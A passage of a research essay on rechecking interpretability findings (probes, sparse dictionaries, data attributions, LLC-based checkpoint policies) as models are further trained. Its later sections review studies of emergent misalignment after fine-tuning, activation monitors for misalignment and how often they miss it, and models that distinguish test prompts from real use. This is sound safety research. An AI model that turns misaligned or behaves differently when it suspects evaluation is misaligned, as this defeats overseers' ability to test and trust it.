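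Tsatsos tested whether probes trained on a base model still work on its successors, using four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos trained the probes to detect harmful requests, using 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person". Each probe was then applied unchanged to two successors of its base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors. The probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the same kind of prompt, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from other sources. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC.

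Probes that transfer can still perform poorly. These probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful. On the prompts from other sources, their advantage over a text-only classifier was sometimes as small as 0.03.

Even if a probe's results stay the same, the model may have changed how it uses the information. Laubrock compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. In every model, probes could detect almost perfectly whether statements containing a negation were true. Several base models didn't use this information in their answers, but their post-trained versions did. Post-training made answers about who wrote a text worse on average. Adding 2,000 labelled examples to the fine-tuning data improved these answers for two kinds of text and reversed them for a third, although the results of probes on the text itself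 changed little.

The easiest retest is to run the old probe, unchanged, on a few hundred labelled examples and refit it only if it fails. If the original claim was about how the model uses the information, the retest also has to examine the model's answers.

### Sparse dictionaries

A dictionary may no longer reconstruct the model's activations, or it may still reconstruct them well while its features respond to different text. The least compute-intensive way to recheck reconstruction is to replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's version of them and measure the rise in loss.

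Results on this test vary between models. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues (2024) on Mistral-7B, where a dictionary trained on the base model recovered 98.85% of the chat model's performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. For an early Gemma model, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

Feature labels may no longer hold after fine-tuning, even when a dictionary still reconstructs activations well. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) recommend monitoring how existing features drift as well as searching for new ones. According to Tsatsos's summary, they found that dictionaries trained on the base model reconstructed the chat model's activations 7% to 8% worse, and that the base features stayed relevant but fired in different patterns. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned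 Reasoning Models* likewise reports that fine-tuning for reasoning repurposes shared features and suppresses some that only the base model had.

Comparing raw activations is not a reliable substitute for rechecking a finding, because they can stay similar while feature activations change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) tracked a one-billion-parameter model through fine-tuning, using a dictionary of features trained beforehand. After 2,000 examples of a logical-inference task, activations in a late layer still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the similarity of the dictionary's feature activations had fallen to 0.557. A large component shared by all activations could explain the gap. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a feature that fires when the second number is positive fires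 only for the first vector.

The fall in Chopra's experiment could mean that the model had begun to use different features, or only that the old dictionary fit the model less well. To tell which, researchers can re-examine the text that most activates the few features a claim depends on, then ablate those features. This takes far less work than training and labelling a new dictionary.

### Data attributions

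A data attribution identifies which training samples helped or hurt a prediction. It can become false because the same sample can help at one point in training and hurt at another. Lee and colleagues point out that classical influence functions don't capture this, since they ignore the order of the data and treat influence as fixed.

The retest that takes the least compute is to estimate the influence again at the later checkpoint for a few dozen pairs of samples. A more direct test is to train two short continuations from that checkpoint, one with extra weight on the sample, and compare their losses. The published evidence comes from pretraining and small networks, so it doesn't show how accurate attributions remain after post-training.

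### Three policies in one training run

A researcher who cares only about the finished model can analyse just that model, treating findings from earlier checkpoints as hypotheses to test on it. Rechecking them during training matters when someone wants to know how a structure arose, intervene before training ends, or choose which checkpoint to release.

The small language model trained for 50,000 steps, with stage boundaries near 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. The policies would work out as follows, with a variant of fixed intervals in the last row:

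| Policy | Checks at steps | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| After each LLC boundary | 900, 6,500, 8,500, 17,000 | The last 33,000 steps, including the final model |
| Every 10,000 steps | 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 | Everything before step 10,000 |
| Final model only | 50,000 | Everything before the end |
| Triple the step each time | 617, 1,852, 5,556, 16,667, 50,000 | LM3 |

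If findings were rechecked every 10,000 steps, the first check would come after three of the four stage boundaries. If a head labelled at step 2,000 failed that check, the researcher couldn't tell whether it had changed in LM2, LM3 or early LM4. The other four checks would all fall in LM5, where Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change.

The boundary policy does much better early on, but its last check is at step 17,000. The head roles that Wang and colleagues compared could have changed after that, so the policy needs at least one more check at the end of training.

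Checking at steps that triple each time takes as many checks as checking every 10,000 steps and needs no LLC estimates, yet it puts a check in four of the five stages. This is partly luck, because a stage whose last step is less than three times its first can fall between two checks, as LM3 does. To guarantee a check in LM3, each check would have to come at no more than about 1.3 times the step of the previous one, which would take about 16 checks between step 900 and the end of training. Much of the advantage of checking at stage boundaries rather than at even intervals comes from models changing faster early in training.

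### Are boundaries worth the compute?

An LLC estimate at one checkpoint might take 3,000 sampling steps, each of which uses about as much compute as three forward passes through the model, for a total of about 9,000 passes. Ablating each of the small language model's 16 heads in turn, plus one normal run for comparison, takes 1,700 passes if each run uses 100 batches, which is a reasonable assumption. When a retest takes much less compute than an LLC estimate, it makes more sense to run the retest at every checkpoint than to estimate the LLC at every checkpoint to decide when to retest.

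Boundaries have other weaknesses as a signal:

- **They come late.** A peak in the curve is visible only after the curve has turned down. If the fall in LM3 was steady, then at step 7,000 the estimate had dropped by about 0.4 after rising by 49, which nobody watching the run would have noticed. This doesn't matter to someone who works through saved checkpoints afterwards, but it does to someone deciding whether to continue training.
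- **They can miss small changes.** In one list-sorting model, a head took on a new role while the LLC of the whole model stayed flat.
- **They can be false alarms.** The boundary at step 17,000 precedes no known change.
- **They may not exist at scale.** The published LLC curves for larger Pythia models are smooth, and it is doubtful what the estimates measure there.

The best argument for using the local learning coefficient (LLC) is that it doesn't require knowing the mechanism in advance. Retesting a known circuit can show that it has failed, but not that a new one has formed. An open-ended search for new circuits takes far more work than a retest, so the LLC could save more work than it takes to estimate if it narrows down where to look.

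But other signals share this advantage. Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy and activations, which take only forward passes to find. For the OLMo model, this gave checkpoints at 2, 4 and 33 billion training tokens, and they added the final one at 3 trillion. Activations kept changing after accuracy had mostly levelled off, so they provided information that accuracy did not. Chopra's results suggest that tracking activations will still miss some changes in features. Lee and colleagues propose using peaks in influence, which would also identify the samples that a transition affects most, but estimating influence also requires sampling.

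Refined LLCs would address the problem of small changes, as they did for the two induction heads that formed at different times within LM4. However, measuring each head separately produces 16 curves instead of one, and choosing which data to measure on requires some of the prior knowledge that the whole-model LLC doesn't need. I would use refined LLCs to choose which heads to ablate, but would not relabel a head based on its curve alone.

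### Abrupt changes during fine-tuning

Rechecking is most pressing for features that bear on a model's goals. Emergent misalignment is the closest thing to a stage transition in this area. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with a minimal adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model, and reported a sharp transition during training. One sign was a turn in the path of the adapter's weights, measured by the cosine similarity between $v_{t+5} - v_t$ and $v_{t-5} - v_t$, where $v_t$ is the adapter's weight vector at step $t$. The similarity is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it doubles back.

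*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with a 14-billion-parameter model and risky financial advice. The model became misaligned and the measure spiked at about step 200, but they found no correlation between the spike and the misaligned answers. The comparison is imperfect because the spike came from a run with the minimal adapter, while the misalignment scores they cite came from a run with larger ones. Still, in later phases of training the measure rose and fell repeatedly without a matching change in behaviour. A turn in weight space is therefore not yet a reliable sign that a model's behaviour has changed.

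The change that matters may also be a small part of the whole. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) summarises a study by Arnold and Lörch (2025) that divided the process into phases. Alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total shift in behaviour, and it degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A measure of the whole model could easily detect the change in style and miss the change in alignment.

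Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar order. Only 2 of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned consistently. Where misalignment appeared, the models had on average learned 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. In DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint was at step 8 of 40. Analysing only the final model would have detected the misalignment but missed the earlier checkpoint that had most of the skill and none of the measured misalignment. Checks every 10,000 steps would be too far apart for a run this short.

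### Do directions found before the change still work?

For probes, the answer is mostly yes. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted seven directions, including honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), from each of four models before fine-tuning. Every ten steps during fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's average activation had moved along each direction. They used other fine-tuning runs, whose misalignment they had measured, to convert the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers.

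On 468 checkpoints from new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of those with a misalignment rate above 6% and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the rest. With seven directions unrelated to alignment, such as humour and formality, the miss rate was 36.9%. In 24 runs that became misaligned, the monitor raised the alarm at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test in 16, earlier in 4 and later in 4. It can replace some expensive testing, but it gives little advance warning.

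The directions generalized better than the alarm threshold. When training updated all the weights instead of an adapter, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones. It failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, and recalibration did not restore reliable detection. The monitor also needs examples of misalignment in its calibration data. With most of them removed, it missed 68% of the dangerous checkpoints.

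A model's state before fine-tuning can help predict the outcome. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

There is much less evidence on whether old steering directions, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, still work. The success of old probes doesn't show that they do. If the relevant direction has rotated by 30°, a push along the old one still has 87% of its length in the right direction, but it also has a perpendicular component half the push's length, which could have other effects.

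Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, come closest to testing whether a direction found at one stage still works later. For two Olmo models, they extracted a direction that separates prompts that look like a test from prompts that look like real use. They did this in the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after each of two later stages of post-training. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 (in the smaller model) or 0.83 (in the larger) with the later directions, which were nearly identical to each other, at 0.998 or more. Steering had a stronger effect at each successive stage. But they used a newly extracted direction each time, so this doesn't show that the base model's direction would have worked later.

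These results suggest rechecking such a direction especially after supervised fine-tuning. Extracting it again takes almost no compute because it comes from only 16 pairs of prompts. Behaviour needs a separate check, because in the larger model the share of answers with some sign that the model suspected a test rose from 3.8% to 6.1% in the last stage, although the direction hardly moved.

A goal-related measure can also become associated with something new after further training. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes an internal signal of whether a model is on the right track. In one base model, this signal was about the same for test prompts and ordinary ones. After fine-tuning on invented documents about a company that evaluates AI systems, it was higher for the test prompts, by about 0.7 standard deviations in one layer. Retesting the signal on the original examples might have missed this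 change.

### Goal-related features and LLC boundaries

No published study seems to have tracked a goal-related feature across LLC boundaries. The stages in Heidari and colleagues' work are the developer's training phases, not stretches between plateaus in an LLC curve, and the studies of emergent misalignment used measures other than the LLC.

One obstacle is that the two kinds of evidence come from different models. The small language model has well-studied stage boundaries but is unlikely to represent anything like a goal. LLC estimates are hardest to interpret in models large enough to represent honesty or evaluation.

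The mouse agent that Elliott and colleagues trained avoids this problem because it has both a measured LLC curve and a clear change of goal. One could fit a probe for the cheese's position during the corner-seeking phase, then apply it unchanged after the transition. Steering with the probe's direction at both checkpoints would show whether the agent had started to use information it already represented or had built a new representation. Pairs of checkpoints the same ratio apart within a single phase would serve as controls.
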